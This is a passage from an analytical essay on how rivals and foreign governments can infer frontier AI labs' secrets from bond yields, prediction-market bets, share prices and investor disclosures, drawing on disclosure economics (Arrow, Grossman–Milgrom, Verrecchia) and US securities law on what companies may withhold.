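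The statistical evidence is fairly good but not overwhelming. With a correction for the number of bonds tested, chance would produce results this extreme about 4% of the time in windows of 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13% of the time in windows of 30. A second test, which makes fewer assumptions about how labs time their releases, gave 8% and 15%.

Economists also disagree about what the fall in yields means. In standard theory, faster expected growth raises yields, because people who expect to be richer want to save less. A simple model in the paper therefore implies that the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. Another explanation is that AI enriches people who save a lot and want safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury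 Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, co-written by the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, challenges the pessimistic reading, and Kung's related research suggests that AI could improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds, however, that yields fall after releases of closed models but rise after releases of open ones.

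A rival lab can learn little from bond yields. They often move by a tenth of a percentage point within days because of inflation data or the central bank, and a fall would not show which lab had a new model.

### Bets on release dates

Prediction markets are much easier to interpret. On Polymarket, the best known, a contract might pay $1 if OpenAI releases a product by Friday and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 20 cents implies a probability of roughly 20%. Because the contract specifies the event, an observer doesn't have to guess what a price change is about. Polymarket records trades on a public ledger under wallet addresses instead of names.

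In early 2026 OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't reveal the person's name or trades. The data company Unusual Whales had separately flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets, on events including the release of GPT-5. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

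The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged a Google software engineer with using confidential company information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. Those bets reportedly concerned search rankings, not AI models. But Dubach reports in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that a wallet whose owner was suspected of having inside access to Google had earlier made over $150,000 by predicting when Gemini 3.0 would launch.

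A rival could combine such a cluster of bets with the market's existing price. Suppose the price implies a 20% chance of a launch this week, and clusters of new wallets appear before half of all launches but in only 5% of other weeks. A cluster is then ten times as likely if a launch is coming, so seeing one raises the odds of a launch from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of 71%. Nobody has published the actual false-alarm rate, though. The best-known examples are all winning bets, and people without inside information also open new wallets to bet on rumours that turn out to be wrong.

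Governments have even more reason to watch these markets. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes six new wallets that made about $1.2 million by betting on the American and Israeli strike on Iran of February 28, 2026. One account first traded 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike. In April prosecutors charged an American soldier with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000, according to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026). In *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), the Anti-Corruption Data Collective identified 152 suspicious wallets in military markets and pointed out that if speculators can follow insiders' bets in real time, intelligence agencies can too.

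So far the AI cases concern launch dates and personnel. A rival gains hours or days of warning from them, which helps it plan a competing launch but not train a model. The platforms have little incentive to stop insider trading. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* noted that Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi have courted people with inside information.

### When a share price reveals a secret

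Lithium was an unusually good case for learning about the bomb from share prices. The bomb needed a specific material, few companies produced it, and one of them was a small, publicly traded company that did little else. That company, Lithium Corporation, had sales of $2.3 million in 1953, so government orders could transform it. Its sales passed $12 million in 1956.

The same secret moves a small company's share price more than a large one's. If a secret contract is worth $2 billion to a supplier, the shares of a $10 billion company should rise by 20%, and those of a $2.5 trillion company by 0.08%. News of a lab's plans is therefore far more likely to show up in the share price of a small data-centre landlord such as TeraWulf than in Amazon's. A new training method may need no unusual material, in which case there is no supplier's share price to watch.

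For a secret to affect a share price, someone who knows it must also trade on it. Newhard notes that insider trading was still legal in 1954. Today an employee who buys a supplier's shares before a secret order risks prison, and that risk probably keeps some information out of prices.

Share prices are harder to interpret when excitement about AI lifts every chip and power company, because a supplier's gain may have nothing to do with its own orders. It helps to compare the supplier with similar companies, as Alchian's method did, but not if they all supply the same few labs.

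Labs' own shares have little trading history against which to judge a price move. Anthropic's have traded only since November 19, 2026, so an analyst who wants 250 ordinary trading days will have to wait until November 2027. Traders on cryptocurrency exchanges bet on both Anthropic and OpenAI before either had listed, and in the Kimi K3 episode the Anthropic contracts fell by 1.8% and the OpenAI contracts by 5.0%. Taboga cautions that such markets may be too thinly traded to reveal much.

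High expectations also hide good news. Suppose investors think a lab has a 90% chance of training a successful new model, and its shares will be worth $100 if it succeeds and $50 if it fails. The price today is

$$0.9 \times \$100 + 0.1 \times \$50 = \$95$$

The shares of a highly valued lab rise by about 5% if word leaks that a training run has worked, and fall by 47% if word leaks that it has failed. A 5% rise is easy to mistake for an ordinary good week, so a rival watching the share price is much more likely to learn of a failure than of a success.

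## Why companies tell investors what they would rather hide from rivals

Traders can reveal a lab's secrets without its consent, but companies also tell outsiders a great deal by choice. No law required Anthropic to publish how much of its research Claude does, and no law requires a private lab to show its forecasts to dozens of venture firms. Economists have studied since the 1960s why companies disclose information that competitors can also see, and when they stop.

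### Arrow's paradox

Kenneth Arrow, who worked at RAND as Alchian did, described why secrets are hard to sell (*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, 1962). Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have "in effect acquired it without cost".

Suppose a lab has found a training method that cuts the compute it needs by three-quarters, and wants investors to pay for that advantage. If it explains the method, an investor who also backs a rival could pass it on, but otherwise investors have to guess what the method is worth. Arrow thought that buyers who have to guess might go by the average value of similar information in the past. If one such method in ten is worth $50 billion and the rest are worthless, investors who use the average will add $5 billion to the value of every lab that claims to have one, including the lab whose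 method is worth $50 billion.

Arrow was writing about people who buy information to use it. An investor buys a share of the profits and only needs to know that the method works. Leppälä, in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, also argued that buyers can often judge beforehand whether information would be relevant to them, but doubt whether the seller has it and will hand it over honestly.

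A lab can answer some of those doubts by letting investors test a model. But to tell whether a good model came from a clever method or just from more chips, investors need to know how much compute the lab used, and rivals would like to know that too.

### Unravelling

A lab whose method works has a strong reason to prove this to investors, who would otherwise treat the lab as average. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that this incentive can lead every company to disclose.

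Suppose the true values of a group of labs are spread evenly between $100 billion and $500 billion. Each lab knows its own value and can prove it, but investors know only the range. If all the labs stay silent, investors will pay the average, $300 billion, for any of them. Every lab worth more than that would gain by proving its value. Once those labs do, the silent ones are worth $200 billion on average, so labs worth between $200 billion and $300 billion would gain by proving their value too. That lowers the average of the rest to $150 billion, and the process continues until only the least valuable lab has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling.

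The result requires that the company can prove what it knows for free, that investors know the company has the information, and that the company cares only about its current share price. These assumptions are reasonable for last quarter's revenue but much less so for an unfinished training run, because investors can't tell whether a silent lab has bad results or none yet.

Ronald Dye studied that problem in 1985. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith's notes for a Stanford course, gives a formula for it. If there is a one-in-four chance that a lab in the example doesn't yet know its value, the formula puts the value of a silent lab at about $233 billion. A lab that knows it is worth less than that keeps quiet and hopes investors will assume it is still waiting for results.

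### Proprietary costs

Real companies also stay silent because competitors would use what they disclosed. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure lowers the present value of the company's cash flows. Robert Verrecchia added a cost of this kind to the unravelling argument in 1983.

In the simplest version of his model, a company worth $x$ loses a fixed amount $c$ if it discloses. It therefore discloses only if $x$ is above a threshold $T$. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so

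$$T - c = E[x \mid x \le T]$$

The left side is what the company is worth after disclosing. The right side is the average value of the companies that stay silent, which is what investors will pay for one of them. If values are spread evenly upward from a minimum of $a$, that average is $(a+T)/2$, and the threshold is

$$T = a + 2c$$

The table applies this to the labs worth $100–500 billion.

| Cost of disclosing | Labs disclose if worth more than | Share that stay silent | Price of a silent lab |
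| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $100 billion | 0% | $100 billion |
| $20 billion | $140 billion | 10% | $120 billion |
| $50 billion | $200 billion | 25% | $150 billion |
| $100 billion | $300 billion | 50% | $200 billion |
| $150 billion | $400 billion | 75% | $250 billion |
| $200 billion or more | none disclose | 100% | $300 billion |

When disclosure costs more, more labs stay silent, and silence is less damaging because better labs are also silent. If disclosure costs nothing, investors assume that a silent lab is the worst one. If it costs $100 billion, they know that a silent lab may be worth anything up to $300 billion.

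In this model, disclosure raises the price of strong labs and lowers the price of weak ones. The average price stays the same, because investors are right on average either way, so the cost of disclosing is a pure loss to the labs. When disclosing costs $50 billion, three-quarters of labs do it, and the loss averages $37.5 billion across all labs. Smith points out that a company would therefore like to commit in advance never to disclose. The loss to society may be smaller, since competitors gain from what they learn. A government trying to keep a lead over a foreign adversary would count that gain as a further loss.

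The least realistic assumption for frontier labs is that disclosure costs them all the same, since the labs with the best methods have the most to lose. In a more realistic version, disclosure still costs most labs $20 billion, but labs worth over $400 billion depend on a method that rivals could copy, so proving their value would cost them $250 billion. Those labs now stay silent. Investors realise that some silent labs are excellent, so they pay about $284 billion for a silent lab, instead of the $120 billion they would pay if the cost were equal. The higher price tempts mediocre labs to stay silent too, and only labs worth between about $304 billion and $400 billion disclose.

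A third of the silent labs in this version are among the very best, and the others are below average or barely above it. An outsider can't tell the two groups apart. Smith notes that Alfred Wagenhofer found such equilibria in 1990, in which companies disclose news only if it is moderately good.

### How rivals react to good news

Whether disclosure hurts a company depends on how its competitors respond. Smith distinguishes news that is good only for the company from news that is good for the whole industry. If a company shows that it has made great technical progress, its competitors may be discouraged and produce less, in which case it has no reason to hide the progress. If it shows strong demand for a product that its competitors also sell, they expand and new ones enter the market.

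Anthropic's revenue figures are mostly the second kind, because they show how much customers will pay for AI from any good lab. But disclosing them probably does less harm than it used to. In a 1990 model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton, which Smith summarises, an established company gains little by hiding good news from a competitor that will probably enter the market anyway. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are already spending so heavily on AI that they probably don't need Anthropic's accounts to persuade them it is worth the money.

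Evidence of a technical lead should discourage rivals, but frontier labs don't seem to quit when they fall behind. A foreign government is even less likely to quit, and it will probably spend more if it believes an adversary is ahead in a technology with military uses.

### Informing investors and rivals at once

In Verrecchia's model, the harm from disclosure is a given number. *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) models where that harm comes from. In their model, companies race to develop an innovation, and a company that knows more than its rivals wants to raise money from investors on good terms. It can convince investors of its lead only by revealing something that its rivals can use.

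A simplified example shows how this leads to partial disclosure. A strong lab knows ten useful training methods and a weak lab knows four. If the strong lab reveals five, investors can be sure it isn't the weak one, and it still keeps five secret. The strong lab raises money on better terms, but its rivals also learn the five methods.

An established lab can avoid this problem by showing investors audited revenue, which reveals a lot about the quality of its models but very little about how it made them. It can also require confidentiality before showing more. The theoretical model fits better when a lab has no product and investors can judge only its ideas.

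In *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988) considered a well-informed company choosing how to raise money and a rival who sees only the financing deal. Investors and the rival both draw conclusions from the terms, and the company's profit then depends on how the rival reacts.

In the example below, investors and a rival think a lab is equally likely to be leading or trailing. If leading and trailing labs get different financing terms, and those terms reveal which kind this lab is, the rival works harder if the lab is leading and less hard if it is trailing.

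| Value of the lab | If the terms reveal its position | If both types accept the same terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading | $300 billion | $380 billion |
| Trailing | $150 billion | $140 billion |
| Average | $225 billion | $260 billion |

If the lab sells a tenth of its shares on the common terms, investors pay $26 billion. A leading lab's existing owners have that cash plus shares worth $342 billion. Their total is $368 billion, compared with $300 billion if the rival knew the lab was leading. A trailing lab's owners get $152 billion instead of $150 billion, because investors overpay for its shares. Owners of both kinds of lab prefer the common terms, so the rival learns nothing from the deal.

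Gertner and colleagues found that the reasonable outcomes are those with the highest average profit before financing costs. If rivals gave up against a known leader, making the leader worth $420 billion, the average with terms that reveal a company's type would be $285 billion, and the two types would choose different terms. In many cases, though, all types choose the same deal in every reasonable outcome.

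Part of this fits the frontier labs well, since rivals do learn the valuation and size of most large rounds. But the labs' investors see much more than those terms, including the confidential documents in the data room, so the price they agree to could reflect private information even if the lab would prefer it not to.

A company can also limit how many people it tells. *Information Disclosure Costs and the Choice of Financing Source* (Yosha, 1995) compares raising money from one financier with raising it from many, which makes sensitive information more likely to reach competitors. Companies with more to lose from a leak choose the single financier. Because the two kinds of financing also differ in cost, competitors can't be certain that a company with one financier is hiding something.

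The earlier example of a pitch deck with 20 or 200 readers gives a rough idea of what this privacy could be worth. If a leak would cost a lab $10 billion, the expected loss is $1.8 billion with 20 readers and $8.7 billion with 200. The lab should therefore be willing to pay almost $7 billion more for its funding to keep the group small.

Yosha had small and medium-sized companies in mind. Google alone could supply the $300 million that Anthropic quietly raised in 2022, but very few investors could supply $65 billion by themselves. Those that could are mostly cloud and chip companies. Some of them build competing models, so using one of these as the only financier would not keep information from a rival.

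### Do rivals read the filings?

Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's former chief executive, has said he read Amazon's and Apple's annual reports when he wanted to understand those companies, because "it's the greatest depth you're going to get, and it's accurate." Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock (2020) quoted him in *Information Flows among Rivals and Corporate Investment* and measured how common the habit is.

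The researchers used the logs of EDGAR, the SEC's online database of filings, which record every download. They matched internet addresses to the companies that owned them to see which of 579 companies had downloaded which competitors' filings between 2004 and 2015. This gave them 252,370 observations, each covering one pair of companies in one year. The average was about one download per pair per year, but the median was zero, meaning that at least half of the observations had no downloads.

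Companies that downloaded more of a competitor's filings were more likely to announce a takeover of that competitor the following year. An increase of one standard deviation, or about five downloads, was associated with 55% to 61% higher odds. Takeovers are rare, so a chance of one in a thousand, for example, would rise to only about 1.6 in a thousand. Downloads also peaked in the month of the announcement, at five or six times their level the year before.

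The results on spending are more relevant to AI. After reading a competitor's filings, companies brought their capital and research spending closer to that competitor's but made their products less similar. The finding on research spending is weaker because it depends partly on a few extreme values. The pattern still makes sense for a prospectus like Anthropic's, which reveals much more about what the company will spend than about how it builds models. A rival can use the prospectus to judge how much compute it needs to keep up, then try to do something different with that compute.

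These are correlations, and a company that already plans to expand probably reads more of its rivals' filings. Bernard and colleagues found evidence of this in US government contractors, whose downloads fell by about 59% relative to those of other companies when budget cuts from 2011 reduced their opportunities. So the downloads show that companies look at rivals' filings when they have investments to decide on, but not how much the filings changed those decisions. The sample also consists mostly of large companies, excludes automated downloading, and can't show what anyone learned about foreign rivals that don't file with the SEC.

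### What secrecy costs

Companies going public may black out sensitive details of their contracts, within legal limits. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, 2016) summarises Boone's research with Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson on 2,199 US offerings from 1996 to 2011. About 40% of the companies had redacted at least one contract, typically removing a price, deadline, specification or milestone payment. The companies that redacted tended to be younger, with high research spending and many competitors, as Verrecchia's theory would suggest.

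The companies that redacted took 13 days longer to go public and sold their shares more cheaply. New shares usually rise on their first day of trading, by 21% on average in this sample, which means the company could have charged more. After allowing for other causes, the rise was about seven percentage points larger for companies that redacted.

Together, these figures imply first-day rises of roughly 18% for companies that disclosed everything and 25% for those that didn't. For the same closing price, the second group sold its shares for between 5% and 6% less. On an offering the size of Anthropic's, that would be about $5 billion. None of the companies in the sample was nearly that large, so the cost to a frontier lab could be quite different. Even so, $5 billion looks small compared with the value of a contract or schedule that a rival could exploit.

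Companies appeared to expect this cost and plan around it. Those that redacted were more likely to sell more shares later, once investors had seen some results, and their insiders sold their own shares more slowly. Over the next three years, the companies were also more profitable and increased their sales faster than others in their industries. Boone takes this as a sign that secrecy protected something valuable. It's also possible that companies with the best contracts had the most reason to redact, and would have done well anyway.

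Smith mentions a 2007 study by Philip Berger and Rebecca Hann, which found that managers tend to withhold the results of individual business segments. Google similarly doesn't publish DeepMind's costs. Smith also mentions a 2021 study by Ian Gow, David Larcker and Anastasia Zakolyukina, which found that executives sometimes refuse to answer investors' questions about amounts of money, places or times. A rival trying to estimate a lab's compute and schedule would want the same details.

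Openness also has financial benefits. The SEC moved companies' filings online in stages from 1993 to 1996. Goldstein, Yang and Zuo (2020), in *The Real Effects of Modern Information Technologies*, found that this wider access lowered companies' cost of capital and increased the amount of equity they raised and invested.

### Mandatory reporting and innovation

If disclosure helps competitors, forcing companies to disclose might discourage them from innovating. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) tested this in up to 26 European countries from 2000 to 2018. European law requires even private limited-liability companies to publish accounts, but countries can exempt small ones, and they set different size limits. Breuer and colleagues applied each country's limits to the same Europe-wide spread of company sizes in each industry, so that local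 differences in company size wouldn't distort the results. They then compared these results with confidential surveys of innovation.

Requiring another 10% of an industry's companies to publish accounts was associated with a 5% fall in the share that innovated, for example from 50% to 47.5%. Margins and sales of products new to the market also fell. Total spending on innovation did not, because a few companies, mostly large ones, spent more. The likely explanation is that large competitors could see from the accounts which small companies had found a profitable niche.

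Germany provided a second test when it began enforcing its reporting rules in 2007. Innovation fell there too, and so did total spending within local markets, especially those with only one or two companies.

For AI, this suggests that requiring companies to publish accounts would harm small specialist companies more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which are large enough to exploit what they read about others. It doesn't suggest that total spending on AI research would fall. But the study mostly concerns small private companies, and its main measure counts any product or process that is new to the company, which is very different from frontier research.

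### One story for investors, another for regulators

The models of Grossman, Milgrom and Verrecchia assume that companies tell the truth or say nothing. But much of what a lab says about its future can't be proved, and it may want investors to think it is far ahead, competitors to think they have time, and regulators to think its AI models are ordinary.

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies statements like these, which a speaker can make freely and nobody can check. It shows that a second audience can make the speaker more honest with the first.

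Suppose a lab gains $10 billion if investors believe it is ahead. If a regulator believes it too, the lab must adopt safeguards, which cost a leading lab $6 billion and a trailing lab $15 billion because the trailing lab has to build them from nothing. If labs can talk to each audience privately, every lab tells investors it is ahead and the regulator it is behind, so neither audience learns anything. If a lab has to make a single public statement, saying it is ahead would bring a leading lab a net gain of $4 billion and a trailing lab a net loss of $5 billion, so both tell the truth.

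The outcome in this example depends on the numbers. If safeguards cost the leader $12 billion, it would publicly claim to be behind, and the claim would be uninformative. Farrell and Gibbons found that a second audience can also undermine communication that would have been honest in private.

Koessler (2008), in *Lobbying with two audiences*, showed that a speaker who can prove their claims may reveal everything in private but not in public, while the reverse doesn't happen. Anthropic's dealings with METR look similar, since METR saw evidence about the pace of Anthropic's research that the company removed from the published assessment.

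A foreign government that obtains a lab's pitch is therefore reading a document written for people who will pay more for good news. The founders may sincerely believe the pitch, because the people who found labs are those who expect enormous success, and investors give the most money to founders who can persuade them. The government may also get claims about a lab second-hand, as Epoch AI did when it relied on OpenAI's investor memo for information about Anthropic's capacity.

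Theranos, an American blood-testing company, falsely told investors that the US military was using its machines on the battlefield in Afghanistan, according to the SEC's 2018 complaint. A foreign intelligence service that stole the pitch could have concluded that the United States had deployed a new medical technology. If the claim had been about AI, the service's government might have sped up its own programme and cut back on testing to close a gap that didn't exist.

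### Enforcement against false AI claims

US authorities punish companies for lying to investors about AI. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, a listed company, over claims about its AI system for taking drive-through orders, which needed human help with most of them. That April, prosecutors in New York charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $40 million, alleging that he told investors its AI completed purchases automatically when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were doing it by hand.

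All of these claims were about what a product already did, so investigators could check them. Forecasts are much harder to punish. In Omnicare v. Laborers (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a prospectus isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, although a company can still mislead readers by omitting facts about the basis for the opinion. A company that sincerely writes "We believe our next model will automate AI research" may therefore be badly mistaken without breaking the law.

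Investors may also be reluctant to sue while they own the shares, since a lawsuit would lower the shares' value. *Strategic Disclosure and the Pricing of Initial Public Offerings* found that companies added bad news to their prospectuses during the sale to protect themselves against lawsuits, but held back good news for strategic reasons. A prospectus may therefore understate a lab's position while its private pitch overstates it.

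The law also covers some understatement. In Basic v. Levinson, the company publicly denied merger talks that were under way, and shareholders who sold too cheaply sued. A listed lab that falsely denied having a powerful new model would run a similar risk. Knowingly lying to a US federal agency about something material is a crime, whether or not anyone trades shares. Neither rule requires a lab to correct a foreign government that has misread its pitch to investors.

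The labs' revenue forecasts are cautious, so not everything in a pitch is inflated. But investors can check revenue within months, while they may never be able to check a claim about a secret lead.

Liability for false statements makes a lab's claim of a decisive lead more believable, but still not reliable. Suppose there's a 10% chance that a lab has such a lead, and that a lab with one would tell investors so 90% of the time. If a lab without one would say the same 45% of the time, hearing the claim raises the probability of a lead only to 18%. If the threat of lawsuits cuts that 45% to 9%, the probability still rises only to 53%. Even at the 9% rate, a government watching ten labs without a lead would have a 61% chance of hearing at least one false claim.

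## What the law lets a company withhold

US securities law punishes false statements much more readily than silence. No statute or SEC rule requires a company to disclose everything its investors would consider important. In Basic v. Levinson, the Supreme Court wrote that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose. A listed lab can therefore withhold news of a breakthrough or a failed training run until something creates a duty to disclose it.

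### When a company has to speak

Most disclosure duties come from the forms a company must file. Annual and quarterly reports must cover set subjects, including trends that managers know about and expect to affect results (required by Item 303). The events that require a Form 8-K, such as the departure of a chief executive, don't include research discoveries or failed training runs.

A company that knows important unpublished facts also has to disclose them before selling or buying back its own shares, or wait. A company that chooses to discuss a subject can't leave out facts that would change the meaning of what it says. Suppose a lab announces that its next model is in training, when it stopped the training three weeks ago because of a serious fault. Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud, prohibits this half-truth, though the lab could lawfully have said nothing about the model.

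The Supreme Court distinguished pure omissions from half-truths in Macquarie v. Moab Partners (2024). Macquarie owned tanks that stored, among other products, a high-sulphur fuel oil that the UN's shipping agency had decided to largely ban from ships by 2020. Its reports didn't discuss the rule. In February 2018 it revealed that customers were renting less tank space, and its shares fell by about 41%. Investors argued that Item 303 had required a warning. The Court ruled unanimously that, even if it had, investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission. It compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

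The SEC can punish a company for leaving out information that a form requires. If a prospectus leaves it out, investors can also sue, because section 11 of the Securities Act covers the omission of required facts. Withholding such facts is therefore riskiest for a lab while it is selling shares to the public.

Several points remain unsettled. In Macquarie the Court did not decide whether a pure omission can be part of a fraudulent "scheme", which other parts of Rule 10b-5 prohibit. Appeals courts disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was true when made, such as a forecast release date. The Court agreed to hear a case against Facebook about companies that describe a risk as hypothetical after it has happened, but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

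Stock exchanges require more disclosure than the federal rules do. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, requires listed companies to promptly publish material information that would affect their share price. A company may delay if early publication would harm it and it can keep the matter secret, but it may have to disclose the information if there are rumours or unusual trading. Nasdaq can halt trading in the shares of a company that breaks this rule, but courts have generally not let investors sue over it.

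### Telling some investors first

The SEC's Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), adopted in 2000, prohibits a listed company from giving important unpublished information only to brokers, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it. If an executive deliberately shares such information with them, the company must publish it at the same time. If the disclosure is accidental, the company has 24 hours or until the start of the next day's trading, whichever is later.

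In 2022 AT&T paid $6.25 million to settle SEC charges that its executives had privately given sales data to analysts at about 20 firms to get them to lower their forecasts.

The rule doesn't apply to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential, so a listed lab can brief a large investor who agrees not to trade. It also doesn't restrict what a company tells the government, the press or its suppliers, unless they are shareholders likely to trade. It doesn't apply to private companies such as OpenAI.

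### Tools for withholding

Even when a company has to file something, it can often leave out details.

| Tool | Condition | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redacting a contract | the detail isn't material, and the company keeps it private | SEC staff can ask for the full text and make the company restore the detail |
| Confidential treatment request | the company shows that an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act applies | protection lasts for a set period and rarely covers material facts |
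| Aggregated reporting | management runs the activities as one unit, or they are similar enough to combine | units with 10% of revenue, profit or assets normally appear separately |
| Delayed report of a cyberattack | the Attorney General finds a substantial risk to national security or public safety | 30 days at first, and at most 120 without a special SEC order |
| SEC rule 0-6 | a government agency has classified the information | an agency has to confirm this in writing |
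| Exchange Act section 13(b)(3) | the head of an agency issues a written directive under presidential authority | expires after a year unless renewed, and covers only book-keeping and accounting controls |

Since 2019 companies have been able to redact contracts without asking the SEC first. If SpaceX had filed its contract with Anthropic, it couldn't have redacted the $1.25 billion monthly fee, which was plainly material to its business, but it might have been able to redact the delivery date of a single batch of chips. Redaction therefore works best for details that matter more to a rival than to an investor, though Boone's research suggests that redacting lowers a company's share price when it goes public.

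A confidential treatment request is slower, because the company has to give the SEC the full document and justify each deletion. A related rule, Rule 83, lets a company ask the SEC to keep parts of its letters to the staff private. The correspondence about Anthropic's prospectus may therefore have gaps when the SEC publishes it.

Alphabet avoids publishing DeepMind's costs by combining them with other costs, but a new accounting standard will make this less effective. Starting with their annual reports for 2027, listed US companies must show how much of each main expense line is staff pay and how much is depreciation. Suppose a lab reports $20 billion of research spending, of which $6 billion is pay and $1 billion is depreciation. Most of the other $13 billion is probably rented compute. A rival would then have an official figure for a split it now has to estimate from leaked margins.

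Half-yearly reports would let companies withhold figures for longer. President Trump called for them in September 2025, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the agency would propose letting companies choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports. The latest published figures can now be about four and a half months old just before the next quarterly report. With half-yearly reports, they could be seven and a half months old. If a lab's capacity triples every year, its last published capacity figure would by then be about 50% too low, compared with 34% now. But investors might still insist on quarterly figures. After Britain stopped requiring quarterly reports in 2014, fewer than a tenth of companies had dropped them by the end of 2015.

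### National-security exemptions

AT&T was an early user of the disclosure delay allowed for cyberattacks. In April 2024 it learned that hackers had copied call records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department twice approved a delay, and AT&T told the public in July. If a foreign state stole the weights of Anthropic's best model, the company could ask for a similar delay, and investors might not hear about the theft for four months.

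Rule 0-6 forbids a company to include classified information in a filing, even if a form calls for it, and a parallel rule covers prospectuses. A company that is unsure whether information is classified must consult the relevant agency before it files.

A lab can't classify its own work. Under the executive order on classification, the government must own or control the information or have had someone produce it. A discovery that a lab makes with its own money and computers doesn't obviously qualify, and no court appears to have decided whether giving it to an intelligence agency puts it under the government's control. A separate law lets the government order secrecy when someone applies for a patent, but it doesn't cover a lab that never applies. In 1978, the government issued such an order to a Wisconsin professor who had invented a cipher device, then lifted it after he protested.

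Section 13(b)(3) is a narrow exception that Congress included in 1977 when it required listed companies to keep accurate books. It protects a company that keeps inaccurate books on the government's orders, for example to hide a payment for a secret project. In 2006 President George W. Bush gave the Director of National Intelligence authority to issue such orders. An annual summary goes only to the congressional intelligence committees, so outsiders don't know how often the power is used. The section doesn't mention fraud, and it is unsettled whether investors could sue a company whose published accounts were wrong because it followed an order.

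### Secret programmes at Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman

Listed defence contractors have raised money under these rules for decades. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35 fighter, includes its classified work in the totals for its ordinary divisions and warns investors that they have less insight into it than into the rest of the business. Northrop Grumman, which builds the B-21 bomber, has said that more than a quarter of its sales come from such work, which it calls "restricted". Investors accept the limited disclosure partly because the customer is the US government, which pays its bills, and because auditors with security clearances can check the accounts.

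A classified programme is hardest to keep secret when it loses money. In January 2025 Lockheed reported losses of about $1.7 billion on classified programmes for the previous quarter, including about $1.3 billion in its missiles division. It said much of the missile loss came from further contract options it now expected the government to take up. A foreign analyst could infer that the United States had a secret missile-related project that was going badly for Lockheed but that the government still wanted.

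Six months later Lockheed reported a $950 million loss on a classified aircraft programme. It blamed problems with design, integration and testing that had affected the schedule and the cost. Its chief executive told analysts that the programme would serve international customers, which narrowed down what it might be.

The size of such a loss says something too. Under the type of contract Lockheed had, the government shares cost overruns up to a ceiling, and the contractor pays everything above it. Accounting rules also make the contractor record the whole expected loss at once:

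$$\text{expected loss} = \text{estimated total cost} - \text{ceiling price}$$

If the ceiling were $5 billion and Lockheed already expected its costs to reach it, a new loss of $950 million would mean its cost estimate had risen to $5.95 billion. An outsider who doesn't know the ceiling still learns that the estimate rose by roughly $950 million.

Northrop revealed more useful information in April 2025, when it took a $477 million charge on the B-21. Part of the charge came from a manufacturing change that would let it build the bombers faster. In explaining its disappointing profits, Northrop showed China's air force that the United States was preparing for a higher production rate.

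Accounting rules make it easier for an AI lab to withhold a failed training run. They treat research as an expense when the company pays for it, so a run that fails appears in the accounts the same way as one that succeeds. The lab would have to report a separate loss only in special cases, for example, if it had promised a government a system at a fixed price. Item 303 of Regulation S-K might still require it to explain a large effect on its results.

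### Keeping foreign owners away from classified work

Companies cleared for classified work are subject to rules separate from CFIUS's reviews of foreign investments. They must report any foreign holder of 5% or more of a class of their shares. If the holder has no right to a board seat, a board resolution barring it from classified information is often enough. A controlling foreign owner may have to transfer most of its voting rights to American citizens with security clearances.

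BAE Systems' American subsidiary has a less drastic arrangement. Its British parent owns all the shares and has representatives on the board, but cleared American directors oversee the classified work, and the parent has no automatic access to it. The parent still receives the profits and the financial results. An AI lab with classified contracts could take foreign money on similar terms, but its owners could still see how much it was spending on compute.

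### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, each lab had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet data private and proves who sent it. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and exact discovery dates.

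Neither the companies nor the government has disclosed whether the flaws weaken the affected standards or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

Anthropic's public offering had closed 15 days earlier. But the labs found the weaknesses "in recent months", so Anthropic may have known about them while it was selling shares. Investors can't tell, because Anthropic hasn't published the dates. The dates probably matter more for investors' legal rights than the names of the algorithms do.

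### What Anthropic owed its investors

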